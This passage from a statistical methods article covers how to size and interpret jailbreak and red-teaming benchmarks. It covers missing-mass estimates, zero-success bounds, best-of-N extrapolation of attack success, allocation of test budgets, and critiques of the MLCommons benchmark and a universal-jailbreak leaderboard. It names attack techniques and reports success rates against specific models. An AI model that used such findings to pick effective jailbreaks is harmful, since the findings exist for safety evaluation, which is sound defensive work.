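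The Good–Turing estimate is imprecise for small samples. *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator* (Skorski, 2021) shows that its typical error is at most about $\sqrt{0.608/n}$, or 16 percentage points for 24 cases. With the counts in this example, the typical error is about 11 points, so the true missing mass could easily be 6% or 28%.

A formal guarantee needs far more data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) states a result by McAllester and Ortiz that bounds the error, with 95% confidence, by $1/n + 2.42\sqrt{\ln(80)/n}$. For 24 cases the bound is 108 percentage points, which guarantees nothing because the error cannot exceed 100. Reducing the bound to 10 points takes about 2,600 cases.

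The estimated missing mass also depends on how finely the analyst divides attacks into types. It will usually be larger with the 131 sub-techniques of PIAtlas than with its six classes, because more types will have only a single case. If every distinct wording counts as a type, the estimate approaches 100%.

Attacks that combine several techniques can also inflate the estimate. If one injection uses three techniques that appear in no other case, the usual formula counts three singletons, which adds 3/24 to the estimate in a sample of 24. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) instead counts the cases that contain at least one singleton, so this injection would add 1/24. On eight programs, the corrected estimate had a median error one fifth as large as the original's.

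A type that appears only once has hardly been tested either. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea to situations that appear in a sample fewer than some minimum number of times, because a system may be unreliable in those too.

### Undiscovered bugs in software

Software testers already use the Good–Turing estimate to judge what they may have missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied it to fuzzing, in which a program feeds huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to the software under test. Each path an input takes through the code counts as a type.

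In one test of an image-processing library, the fuzzer had generated 63.6 million inputs after 12 hours, and 447 paths had appeared exactly once. The estimated probability that the next input would take a new path was therefore about 1 in 142,000. After 24 hours, 95 paths had appeared exactly once among 124.8 million inputs, and the estimate fell to about 1 in 1.3 million.

None of these inputs crashed the library. Böhme treats a path that ends in a crash as its own type, so a crash on the next input would be a new type. The probability of such a crash therefore cannot exceed the missing mass.

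This reasoning applies only to inputs that the fuzzer can generate. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) gives the example of a phone app flaw that appears only when the battery is low. A fuzzer that cannot simulate a low battery will never find the flaw, however long it runs, and the estimate does not include it. The estimate describes the risk from an attacker whose fuzzer is no more powerful than the tester's.

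The mathematics also assumes that the fuzzer generates inputs in the same way throughout, but many fuzzers build on inputs that have already reached new code. Böhme's preliminary evaluation found reasonably small errors even for a fuzzer of this kind, but *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) later found that the standard estimators substantially understate the risk when the fuzzer adapts. It also found that reaching an acceptable risk may take orders of magnitude more testing than those estimators suggest. Attack methods that revise their prompts after each reply could cause the same error.

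Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, apply the same ratio to people instead of fuzzers. They use it to estimate how likely users of newly released software are to meet a defect that nobody met during beta testing. They call the ratio a conservative upper bound, but it is an upper bound only on average. In their simulation of 20 equally common defects and 25 encounters, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true missing mass averaged 27.7%, but the estimate understated the risk in 47% of samples. With 100 encounters, it understated the risk in 11%.

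Every encounter in this simulation involves a defect, so the result is the share of defect encounters that would involve a new defect. Converting it to a share of users requires counting the users who met no defect. Similarly, if a sample contains only successful attacks, the ratio estimates the share of the next successes that will be of a new type, not the share of the next attacks that will succeed.

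The method also needs records of how often users meet each defect. Public bug lists lack these records because people usually report a defect only once, however many users it affects, so nearly every defect on such a list would be a singleton.

### Benchmarks are not random samples of attacks

Benchmark authors choose their cases, so they also determine the number of singletons. The invented benchmark has six scenarios for each of four mechanisms, so no mechanism appears exactly once and the estimated missing mass is zero. A benchmark with one scenario for each of 24 mechanisms would have an estimated missing mass of 100%, although it covers six times as many mechanisms. Both estimates result from the design and provide no information about attacks outside the benchmark.

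The estimate makes more sense for attacks that nobody has selected, such as those in a company's logs or the entries in a public competition, but even these may not be independent. If each participant submits dozens of variants of one idea, few types will appear only once, and the estimate will be too low. Counting participants instead of submissions would reduce this problem.

Even a random sample of past attacks would not predict what attackers do next. Suppose a mechanism makes up 1% of the attacks in a company's logs, and a new defence stops every attack except those that use it. Attackers then have a strong reason to switch to that mechanism, and its share could rise from 1% to nearly 100%. The missing mass describes the process that produced the sample, so it places no limit on the share of future attacks that will use an unseen mechanism when attackers deliberately look for gaps.

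### When every attack fails

Suppose testers run $n$ independent attacks and none succeeds. If the true success rate is $p$, this result has probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p_{\max})^n=0.05,\qquad p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

At any higher success rate, testers would see no successes less than 5% of the time. For 24 attacks the bound is 11.7%.

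Because $\ln 0.05$ is close to $-3$, and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small, the bound is about $3/n$. Kaur credits this approximation, the *rule of three*, to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

| Attacks, all unsuccessful | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39.3% | 50% |
| 24 | 11.7% | 12.5% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.58% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 0.14% |

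These bounds are one-sided. A two-sided 95% interval leaves only 2.5% in the upper tail, so for 24 attacks it extends to 14.2%.

The first row applies to a single mechanism in the invented benchmark, where one method makes six attacks of each kind on each model. If all six attacks fail, the mechanism might still work more than a third of the time.

The upper bound on the success rate is higher if the scenarios are correlated. With a correlation of 0.1 between scenarios that share a mechanism, the beta-binomial model described earlier raises the bound for the 24 scenarios from 11.7% to about 14.6%. The bound is also higher if the judge misses successful attacks. If it detects only half of them, 24 apparent failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 23.5%.

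### How strong the evidence from a clean result is

An upper bound shows which success rates remain plausible. Kaur also calculates how far a result should shift someone's belief between two particular rates, such as 1% for a risky model and 0.5% for a safer one. The calculation uses a *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the result at the higher rate $p_1$ divided by its probability at the lower rate $p_0$. For no harmful replies and for exactly one, the ratios are

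$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^n,\qquad \Lambda_1=\frac{p_1}{p_0}\left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^{n-1}.$$

A ratio below 1 means the result supports the lower rate over the higher one. The table shows how strong the evidence from each result is with 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, when the lower rate is half the higher one.

| Rates compared | No harmful replies | One harmful reply |
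|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | Favours the lower rate by a factor of 13.7 | Favours the lower rate by a factor of 6.8 |
| 0.5% and 0.25% | Favours the lower rate by a factor of 3.7 | Favours the lower rate by a factor of 1.8 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | Favours the lower rate by a factor of 1.3 | Favours the higher rate by a factor of 1.5 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | Favours the lower rate by a factor of 1.03 | Favours the higher rate by a factor of 1.9 |

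Finding only one harmful reply in 520 prompts can be evidence of safety. A model with a 1% harm rate would produce 5.2 harmful replies on average, and one with a 0.5% rate would produce 2.6. A single harmful reply is below both averages, but it is less likely from the riskier model.

When harm is rare, both models will probably produce no harmful replies, so seeing none hardly distinguishes them. A single harmful reply is stronger evidence. With 520 prompts, the two results are equally strong evidence when the higher of the two models' harm rates is about 0.133%. This rate is inversely proportional to the number of prompts, so it would be about a tenth as high for a benchmark ten times as large.

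Finding no successes in 24 cases can be strong evidence only about high success rates. This result is 17 times as likely at a true rate of 10% as at 20%, but only 1.13 times as likely at 0.5% as at 1%.

How strong the evidence must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a regulator initially considers both rates equally likely, and thinks that releasing the riskier model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The evidence must then favour the lower rate by a factor of 100. Kaur calculates that this takes 915 clean prompts if the higher rate is 1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

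All of this concerns how often a model produces harmful replies. One confirmed example is enough to refute a claim that the model can never produce a certain output, but no number of tests without that output can prove the claim.

The same mathematics shows why a high attack success rate does not make a test informative. Let $q_1$ be the probability that an attack campaign succeeds against an unsafe model and $q_0$ the probability that it succeeds against a safe one. A failed campaign favours the safe model by a factor of $(1-q_0)/(1-q_1)$. Kaur gives hypothetical examples:

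| Success against an unsafe model | Success against a safe model | How far one failed campaign favours the safe model |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | Factor of 9 |
| 90% | 85% | Factor of 1.5 |
| 90% | 90% | No evidence either way |

A campaign might "succeed" against safe models, for example because its judge accepts harmless replies. If it succeeds as often against safe models as against unsafe ones, its failure provides no evidence of safety. By contrast, one failed campaign of the kind in the first row provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts from a fixed benchmark used to compare rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. To estimate $q_1$, testers must try the procedure on a model they know is unsafe. According to Kaur, laboratories often build such models but almost never report the result. Estimating $q_0$ is harder because it requires a model they know is safe.

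These likelihood ratios assume that the trials are approximately independent, so the earlier cautions about correlated prompts and adaptive campaigns apply here too.

A clean result also applies only to prompts like the ones tested. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The benchmarks therefore do not represent ordinary use, though they may still represent deliberate attacks, which the comparison did not include.

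### From a few attempts to many

An attack that fails on the first attempt may succeed on the hundredth. To predict how often this will happen, testers have to account for differences in difficulty between scenarios. These differences probably explain why DeepInception gained less from extra attempts than the simple formula predicted.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model these differences with a method called SABER. They assume that each scenario has its own success probability $\theta$ per attempt and that these probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The share of scenarios that survive $N$ independent attempts is the average of $(1-\theta)^N$ over this distribution. For large $N$, it shrinks in proportion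 to $N^{-\alpha}$:

$$1-\mathrm{ASR}_N\approx\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions.

Testers make $n$ attempts at each scenario, count the successes and find the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make those counts most likely. The most accurate version of SABER in most settings then starts from the success rate at $n$ attempts and extrapolates only the remaining failures:

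$$\widehat{\mathrm{ASR}}_N=1-(1-\mathrm{ASR}_n)\left(\frac nN\right)^{\hat\alpha}.$$

A small $\alpha$ means that many scenarios have success probabilities close to zero, so extra attempts help slowly. (Feng and colleagues state the reverse in one passage, but it contradicts their formula.)

One of the tested attacks randomly scrambles and recapitalises the text of a request. Against GPT-4.1-mini, with one of two judges, the fitted values were $\alpha=0.37$ and $\beta=2.14$. These imply success rates of about 15% with one attempt, 77% with 100 and 90% with 1,000. If every request had the same 15% chance per attempt, the success rate would pass 99% after 30 attempts. The fitted values also imply that if the first 100 attempts on a request fail, there is about a 57% chance that at least one of the next 900 will succeed.

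Feng and colleagues tested three attack methods on two target models with two judges, which makes 12 settings. They made 10,000 attempts at each of 159 HarmBench requests to find the success rate at 1,000 attempts, then tried to predict it from samples of 100 attempts per request. SABER's average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 points for a simpler method that treats each request's observed success rate as exact. The simpler method therefore assumes that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed.

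The average makes prediction look easier than it is, because in six of the 12 settings attacks succeeded on more than 97% of requests within 1,000 attempts, which left little room for error. In the other six, SABER's average error was 2.5 points and the simpler method's was 17.3. SABER's largest error was 6.05 points, when it predicted 82.5% and the true figure was 88.6%. Nine of its 12 predictions were too low and two were too high, so its errors tend to make models look safer than they are.

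SABER can also predict when one method will overtake another. With a single attempt against GPT-4.1-mini, a trained attack model called ADV-LLM succeeded more often than text scrambling, but scrambling overtook it at 15 attempts. Scrambling's larger $\alpha$ (0.37, compared with 0.16 for ADV-LLM) is consistent with this.

The predictions required 15,900 attempts in each setting, with 100 attempts at each of 159 requests. When Feng and colleagues used only 40 requests, the average error rose from 1.7 to 2.9 points. They did not test a set as small as 24 requests, or the most expensive frontier models.

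The beta distribution fitted the data acceptably in nine of the 12 settings. It assumes that every scenario has some chance of success, which matters for long extrapolations because the predicted rate eventually reaches 100%. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a fraction $\pi$ of scenarios can never succeed and the rate levels off at $1-\pi$. But 100 failures are about as likely when success has a probability of one in a million as when it is impossible, so the data may not show which version is right.

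### Applying the three calculations to one sample

Suppose the company from the earlier example tries each of its 24 logged attacks once on a new model. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass stays at 17% whether all the attacks fail or all succeed, because it depends only on how often each type of attack appears in the sample.

With 95% confidence, the exact bound implies that at most 11.7% of attacks from this source would succeed on the first attempt. Because the attacks were sampled at random, the bound applies to the overall success rate, including types that the sample missed, but it does not limit the success rate of any one type. If the unseen types make up about 17% of attacks, they could succeed about 70% of the time without pushing the overall rate above the bound.

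SABER cannot add anything here. One attempt per scenario gives no information about how much the scenarios differ, and with no successes, the best-fitting success rate is zero for any number of attempts. Yet the results are compatible with very different outcomes under repeated attempts. If every attack had a 5% chance per attempt, 40% would succeed within ten attempts, whereas if 5% of attacks always succeeded and the rest never did, the rate would stay at 5%. Testers can distinguish these possibilities only by repeating the attacks.

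## Dividing a fixed budget between breadth and precision

With a fixed number of runs, every kind of attack added to a benchmark leaves fewer runs for the others. Success rates for each kind become less precise, but the overall average keeps its precision if every kind counts equally. The best division therefore depends on what the team wants to claim. Comparing two methods' averages mostly requires more scenarios, while looking for weaknesses requires more attack mechanisms and a second round of tests to confirm the findings.

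### What 600 runs can show

Suppose a team has a budget of 600 runs of one attack method on one model, each on a different scenario. The table compares two ways of allocating them, with 95% margins of error for a method that succeeds about half the time.

| What the team wants to know | 24 cells, 25 runs each | 6 cells, 100 runs each |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate in one cell | ±20 points | ±10 points |
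| Average over the tested cells | ±4 points | ±4 points |
| Average over a wider population of cells | ±9 points | ±22 points |
| Chance of seeing a weakness that works 5% of the time in one cell | 72% | 99% |

The second row is the same for both designs because the number of cells, $C$, cancels out. Each cell gets $600/C$ runs, so the variance of an equally weighted average is

$$\frac{1}{C^2}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{p(1-p)}{600/C}=\frac{p(1-p)}{600}.$$

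The third row treats the cells as a random sample from a larger set whose true success rates have a standard deviation of 20 points. For a claim about that larger set, spreading the budget over more cells makes the average more precise.

Unequal weights change the second row. If one of the 24 cells represents half of all real attacks and the team gives it only 25 runs, the margin for the weighted average grows from 4 to 10 points. Giving that cell half of all runs would bring the margin back to 4 points.

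Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the benefit of breadth on GSM-Symbolic, which generates variants of school mathematics questions from templates. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten.

### From a claim to a design

A team can work from the claim to the number of runs in six steps:

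1. Write the claim as a sentence that could turn out to be false.
2. Name the populations of scenarios, mechanisms and models, and decide whether each is a complete list or a sample from something larger.
3. Set the smallest difference that would matter to a reader.
4. Run a pilot to estimate how much results vary between scenarios, between models and between repeated runs.
5. Simulate the planned analysis to find its power.
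6. Allocate the runs, and narrow the claim if the budget is too small.

The pilot has to repeat some runs because, as Anand points out, with one run per combination nobody can separate random noise from effects specific to that combination. It also needs enough source questions. Qiu used pilots to predict how much a score's standard deviation would grow if the problems came from fewer templates. With six source questions, 90% of the predictions had errors between −38% and +20%. With 15, the range was −11% to +16%, and Qiu recommends using at least 15.

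Such a pilot can require more model calls than the evaluation itself. Qiu's used 2,560 calls to plan a test of 1,600, so this approach is worthwhile only if the team reuses the pilot's estimates or already has results from earlier systems. Qiu's correction also worked poorly for success within 16 attempts, the measure closest to an ASR with a high attempt limit. On the most concentrated design, its 95% intervals contained the true score only 76% of the time.

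The simulation generates benchmarks in which the true difference is the smallest one that matters. For each benchmark, it draws success probabilities with the spread seen in the pilot, uses them to generate successes and failures, and applies the planned test. The estimated power is the share of benchmarks with a significant result. With 2,000 repetitions, the estimate is accurate to about two percentage points.

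The Python library evalci has a power function for simple cases that calculates either the number of items needed to detect a given difference or the power a given number of items provides. By default, it uses the formula for two separate samples. A simulation option adds a correlation setting, which is the fraction of items on which shared difficulty links the two results. Chandrahas describes this as a simplified setting and its results as indicative.

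The library is designed to compare models, but it can compare attack methods if their names are entered in the model column. A design with several target models, or with user tasks crossed with injection tasks, needs its own simulation. Chandrahas describes independent checks of the library's intervals, tests and corrections, but not of its power function. A planner can check that function against a known answer, such as the 385 scenarios per method needed to distinguish 40% from 50%.

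### The best number of repeats

Repeating a scenario is usually cheaper than writing a new one, but it reduces only the variation between runs. Let $c_s$ be the cost of preparing a scenario and $c_r$ the cost of one repeat. Let $\sigma_b^2$ be the variance between scenarios and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance between repeats. With $n$ scenarios and $K$ repeats of each, the variance of the average is $(\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2/K)/n$ and the cost is $n(c_s+Kc_r)$. For a fixed budget $B$, the variance is therefore

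$$\frac{1}{B}\left(\sigma_b^2+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{K}\right)(c_s+Kc_r).$$

When the brackets are multiplied out, only $Kc_r\sigma_b^2$ and $c_s\sigma_w^2/K$ depend on $K$. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

$$K^*=\sqrt{\frac{c_s}{c_r}\cdot\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}}.$$

If adding a scenario uses almost none of the budget, the formula gives a number below one, so each scenario should run once. In Miller's example with evenly spread success probabilities, the variance between runs of the same scenario is twice the variance between scenarios. A scenario that uses as much of the budget as 50 runs should then run ten times.

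The formula assumes that the team can always obtain more scenarios. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) describes a case where the supply was limited. In a pilot on 30 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance. The resulting plan used the 170 remaining questions first and then added new wordings of the prompt. A plan that only added questions stopped improving when they ran out.

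The formula also applies only to averages. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) analyses a measure whose error includes a term that shrinks with the square of the number of repeats. For such a measure, some repetition can be best even if a new item uses no more of the budget than a repeat.

### Enlarging the 24-scenario benchmark for an average

The invented benchmark compares methods A and B on 24 scenarios and three models. Suppose the team wants to detect a lead of 10 points. If A's lead has a standard deviation of 20 points across models, the team would need at least 34 models to support a claim about models in general. It therefore limits the claim to these three models, giving equal weight to the same four mechanisms.

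Each scenario's score is now A's lead averaged over three models. With the standard deviations assumed earlier (20 points for scenarios and 45 for the remainder), the variance of this score is $400+2025/3=1075$ squared points. If every combination is run once, 24 scenarios are enough to detect a lead of about 20 points.

Suppose a pilot shows that 1,425 of the 2,025 comes from variation between runs and 600 from effects specific to one model in one scenario. Averaging over three models reduces these to 475 and 200, so $\sigma_w^2=475$ and $\sigma_b^2=400+200=600$. Writing and reviewing a scenario costs $60, and one repeat (two methods on three models) costs $3. The best number of repeats is $\sqrt{20\times475/600}\approx4$.

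The table gives the smallest design with equal numbers per mechanism that detects a 10-point lead with 80% power in a t-test.

| Repeats | Scenarios | Runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 | 528 | $5,544 |
| 2 | 68 | 816 | $4,488 |
| 3 | 64 | 1,152 | $4,416 |
| 4 | 60 | 1,440 | $4,320 |
| 8 | 56 | 2,688 | $4,704 |

Four runs per scenario cost 22% less than one, although they use almost three times as many runs in total. Two, three and four runs per scenario cost nearly the same, so the pilot's estimates don't have to be very accurate. If a language model could write equally good scenarios for $1 each, one run per scenario would be best.

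### Enlarging it to find vulnerabilities

A team looking for weaknesses could instead use the same 1,440 runs to apply 16 mechanisms to 30 attacker goals, trying each combination once on each of the three models. If a mechanism succeeds on 10% of goals against some model, the team has a 96% chance of seeing at least one success. With the original six scenarios per mechanism, one method would have a 47% chance of at least one success. The 60-scenario design for averages would miss any weakness that appears only in the other 12 mechanisms.

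If each of the 48 combinations of mechanism and model had a 10% success rate, the team would still miss about two of them. One run per goal is a good choice for measuring single attempts, but a claim about attackers who try again needs evidence from repeated attempts.

False alarms are a bigger problem in this design. If the judge wrongly accepts 1% of harmless replies, 26% of the cells without any weakness will show at least one apparent success. The team should read the successful replies and then test the suspect mechanisms on new goals, as with any method picked for its high score.

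### Getting more from the same runs

Pairing, described earlier, makes most comparisons more precise, but the shared scenarios must be fair to each method. They are unfair if the team kept only the scenarios where its own method succeeded.

*Stratified sampling* fixes how many scenarios come from each mechanism or type of harm, so the mix can't change by chance. The groups must be weighted to match the claim being made. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, Qiu found that drawing five tasks from each of eight repositories made scores slightly less variable than drawing 40 tasks at random. But choosing repositories with equal probability lowered scores by three to four points, because it changed the mix of tasks.

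A pilot can show which cells need more runs. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of AI evaluation, proposes running every question a few times, then adding runs where results vary most. This method, *Neyman allocation*, gives each question a number of runs proportional to the standard deviation of its results. Applied to cells, it makes the average more precise but can make weaknesses harder to find. Suppose attacks succeed 50% of the time in 12 cells and 5% of the time in the other 12. With 600 runs, each cell in the first group gets about 35 runs and each cell in the second gets about 15. Compared with an equal split of 25 runs per cell, this lowers the standard error of the average by only 7% but raises the chance of seeing no success in a given 5% cell from 28% to 46%.

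In a pairwise combination design, each test gives information about several properties. The design in the earlier example covered 74 pairs of categories with 30 tests. But estimating each property's separate effect requires the effects to be roughly additive.

A *hierarchical model* lets cells share information. It moves each cell's observed success rate $\hat p_c$ towards the overall average $\bar p$:

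$$\tilde p_c=\lambda_c\hat p_c+(1-\lambda_c)\bar p,\qquad \lambda_c=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s_c^2},$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance of true success rates between cells and $s_c^2$ is the sampling variance in cell $c$. Suppose five of six attacks succeed in a cell, the overall rate is 50% and $\tau$ is 20 points. The estimate moves from 83% to 66%, and its margin shrinks from about 40 points to 28. With 25 runs per cell the margin shrinks only from 20 points to 17.5, and with 100 it hardly changes.

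The model assumes that the cells are similar enough that data from one helps estimate the others, and that the team knows $\tau$, which it can't estimate well from four mechanisms. The model also pulls an unusually weak cell towards the average, although that cell may be what a search for vulnerabilities is meant to find.

### The MLCommons benchmark

The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0 spreads its runs over many harms and attacks. Maple and colleagues tested each of the benchmark's 264 requests in its original form and again with jailbreaks applied. The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.1% to 18.7% across eight models and 11 usable attacks. They call this 7.6-percentage-point increase the *resilience gap*.

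The models were chosen by a fixed rule, which ranked open models in one provider's catalogue by monthly downloads and allowed one per developer in each of two size classes. The plan was to test five small and five large models, but two of the small ones became unavailable, leaving eight. The rule is reproducible, but the resulting sample represents only popular open models from that catalogue.

The average depends heavily on the mix of models. The three small models had a mean gap of about 21 points, which implies a mean close to zero for the five large models. With the planned five small models, equally vulnerable on average, the overall gap would have been about 10 points.

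The team also selected the configurations for each attack, trying documented ones on about 15 other requests and three models and keeping those that succeeded most. This suits a test of strong attacks but doesn't estimate how a typical configuration performs. One of the three models was also among the eight test targets, and a version of it had helped to generate one attack. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made its resilience gap too large.

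The published results have no margins of error. For one model at the average baseline rate, 264 baseline replies give a margin of about four points, and the attacked replies add further uncertainty. The design can therefore detect a fall of 20 points on one model, but the 3.3-point gap for GPT-OSS 120B could be due to chance. For one model and one type of harm, the baseline has only 24 replies. Even pooled over eight models, the 1.56% baseline for violent crimes is three unsafe replies out of 192.

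The judge adds uncertainty that more requests would not remove. On human-labelled replies, it passed 16.4% of unsafe ones as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe ones as unsafe. These error rates can't apply to the whole benchmark, because the judge would then flag 37.9% of replies even if all of them were safe, and the benchmark's reported unsafe rate is only 18.7%. The labelled replies were probably harder to judge than most, so readers can't use these error rates to correct the results.

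Maple and colleagues describe version 1.0 as a "design study", meaning a first run that shows which parts of the process need larger samples. It is large enough for that purpose and for detecting large drops in a named model's safety, but too small to rank models on each type of harm. With only 11 attacks in seven categories, a difference between categories may reflect one unusually effective attack. For version 1.1, they plan more human labels, a better judge and more attacks.

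### The AI Security Leaderboard

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, used a screen-and-confirm design for a different question. They looked for *universal jailbreaks*, defined as attacks that succeed on at least 75% of the goals in one domain. The five domains were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

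They collected 67 techniques that can form more than 100 million combinations, and tested 1,000 combinations drawn at random and 500 chosen by an expert. They first tested each combination on eight goals per domain. They tested those that succeeded on at least half of these on 24 new goals, with the same pass mark. The combinations that passed both rounds were tested on all 72 goals in the domain and had to succeed on 75%.

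The first screen takes 60,000 attacks per model, while testing every combination on every goal would take 540,000. If outcomes are independent, the chance of passing each stage is as follows.

| True success rate | At least 4 of 8 | At least 12 of 24 | At least 54 of 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 50% | 64% | 58% | Under 0.1% |
| 75% | 97% | 99.8% | 56% |
| 85% | 99.7% | Over 99.9% | 99% |

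Eight goals are enough for the first stage because it only has to separate very strong attacks from weak ones. The last stage uses all 72 goals in the domain, which appear to include the 32 used for screening, so it is less independent than it could be. This overlap would favour attacks close to the 75% mark, but an attack that succeeds 90% of the time would pass on new goals too.

In July 2026, the random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The expert's 500 combinations produced 385 for Grok, 231 for Gemini, and none for the other two. These differences are far too large to be due to chance, but the design can't show which of the two models with no universal jailbreaks is safer.

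Universal jailbreaks may exist even when a test finds none. When 1,000 randomly chosen combinations all fail, the 95% upper bound on the share of universal jailbreaks is 0.3%. In a space of more than 100 million combinations, that bound allows for hundreds of thousands. The test also excluded attacks that adapt to the model's replies.

The automated judge probably made the counts too low. It missed 23.6% of human-confirmed successes overall and 33% in biology. If it missed successes evenly, an attack that always worked would score only 67% in biology and fail the final test. The misses can't be that even, because ten attacks passed in biology against the older Grok 4.3. Still, the judge's errors weaken the evidence from the random search, which found no universal biological jailbreak for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. False alarms matter much less, since the judge wrongly accepted only 2.3%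 of failures and an attack must succeed on 54 goals.

To estimate an attacker's costs, Timm and colleagues assume a final test with 103 goals. This is the number needed to distinguish a success rate of 85% from one of 75% with 80% power and a 5% chance of accepting an attack at exactly 75%. Keeping that chance at 5% requires a pass mark of about 85 goals, but their cost model uses 78. An attack with a true rate of 75% would reach 78 almost half the time, before a discount that the cost model applies to borderline attacks. The lower pass mark matters little for comparisons between models, which kept the same order under every setting the team tried.

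The leaderboard is therefore sized to find reliable attacks and to separate models that have many from models where they are rare, not to measure average success rates. An attack that works 40% of the time never counts, although it could still be dangerous. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* instead reports the chance of a break within one attempt, which can't be compared with counts of universal jailbreaks. By November 2026 it listed newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra at 1.4% for chemical misuse and Gemini 4 Neon at 5.7%.

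### The case for small benchmarks

A single success can prove that a vulnerability exists, if the testers reproduce it and check the reply by hand. Timm and colleagues argue that any universal jailbreak in a domain with severe risks is a reason to improve safeguards, however many are found. But one success doesn't show how often an attack works or whether another method is better.

A few cases are enough to detect a large effect, as the eight-goal screen shows. A team that expects its method to raise the success rate from 10% to 75% would waste money on 500 scenarios. But nobody knows the size of the effect beforehand, so the team should decide before the test on the smallest difference it wants to detect and treat smaller ones as unresolved.

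Careful scenarios also take a lot of work to write. For half of the leaderboard's goals, Timm and colleagues generated 15 candidates for each of 30 subdomains and revised them in up to three rounds. Three models then rated the candidates, and the team selected 180. Two outside experts reviewed each one for technical realism and potential harm. A few dozen scenarios of this quality can measure success better than hundreds of vague requests. But even 24 excellent scenarios leave a margin of error of about 20 points around a 50% success rate, and any claims based on them have to allow for it.

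### What a benchmark report should state

Readers can judge whether a benchmark is large enough for its claims if the report includes these items:

- the exact claim, and the scenarios, mechanisms and models to which it applies
- how the team chose the scenarios, and whether any method or model influenced the choice
- separate counts of attacker goals, templates, scenarios, mechanisms, methods, models and runs
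- the version and settings of each model, and the dates of the tests
- the limit on attempts, the number of calls to the target and attacker models, and the results of sending the original requests without an attack
- the definition of success, and the judge's rates of false alarms and missed successes on replies from the same benchmark
- the smallest difference that matters, the minimum detectable effect and the assumptions behind it
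- confidence intervals, the unit of analysis and the method used to account for clustering
- the number of comparisons the team made, and any correction for them
- the list of attack types used to measure coverage, with attempts and successes for each cell, including empty ones
- which data the team used to choose attacks or settings, and which fresh data confirmed the results
- the outcome of every run, labelled by scenario, method and model

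Researchers can publish outcomes without publishing the attacks. A table that lists the outcomes for each scenario under a code number is enough for readers to recalculate the error bars and test paired differences.
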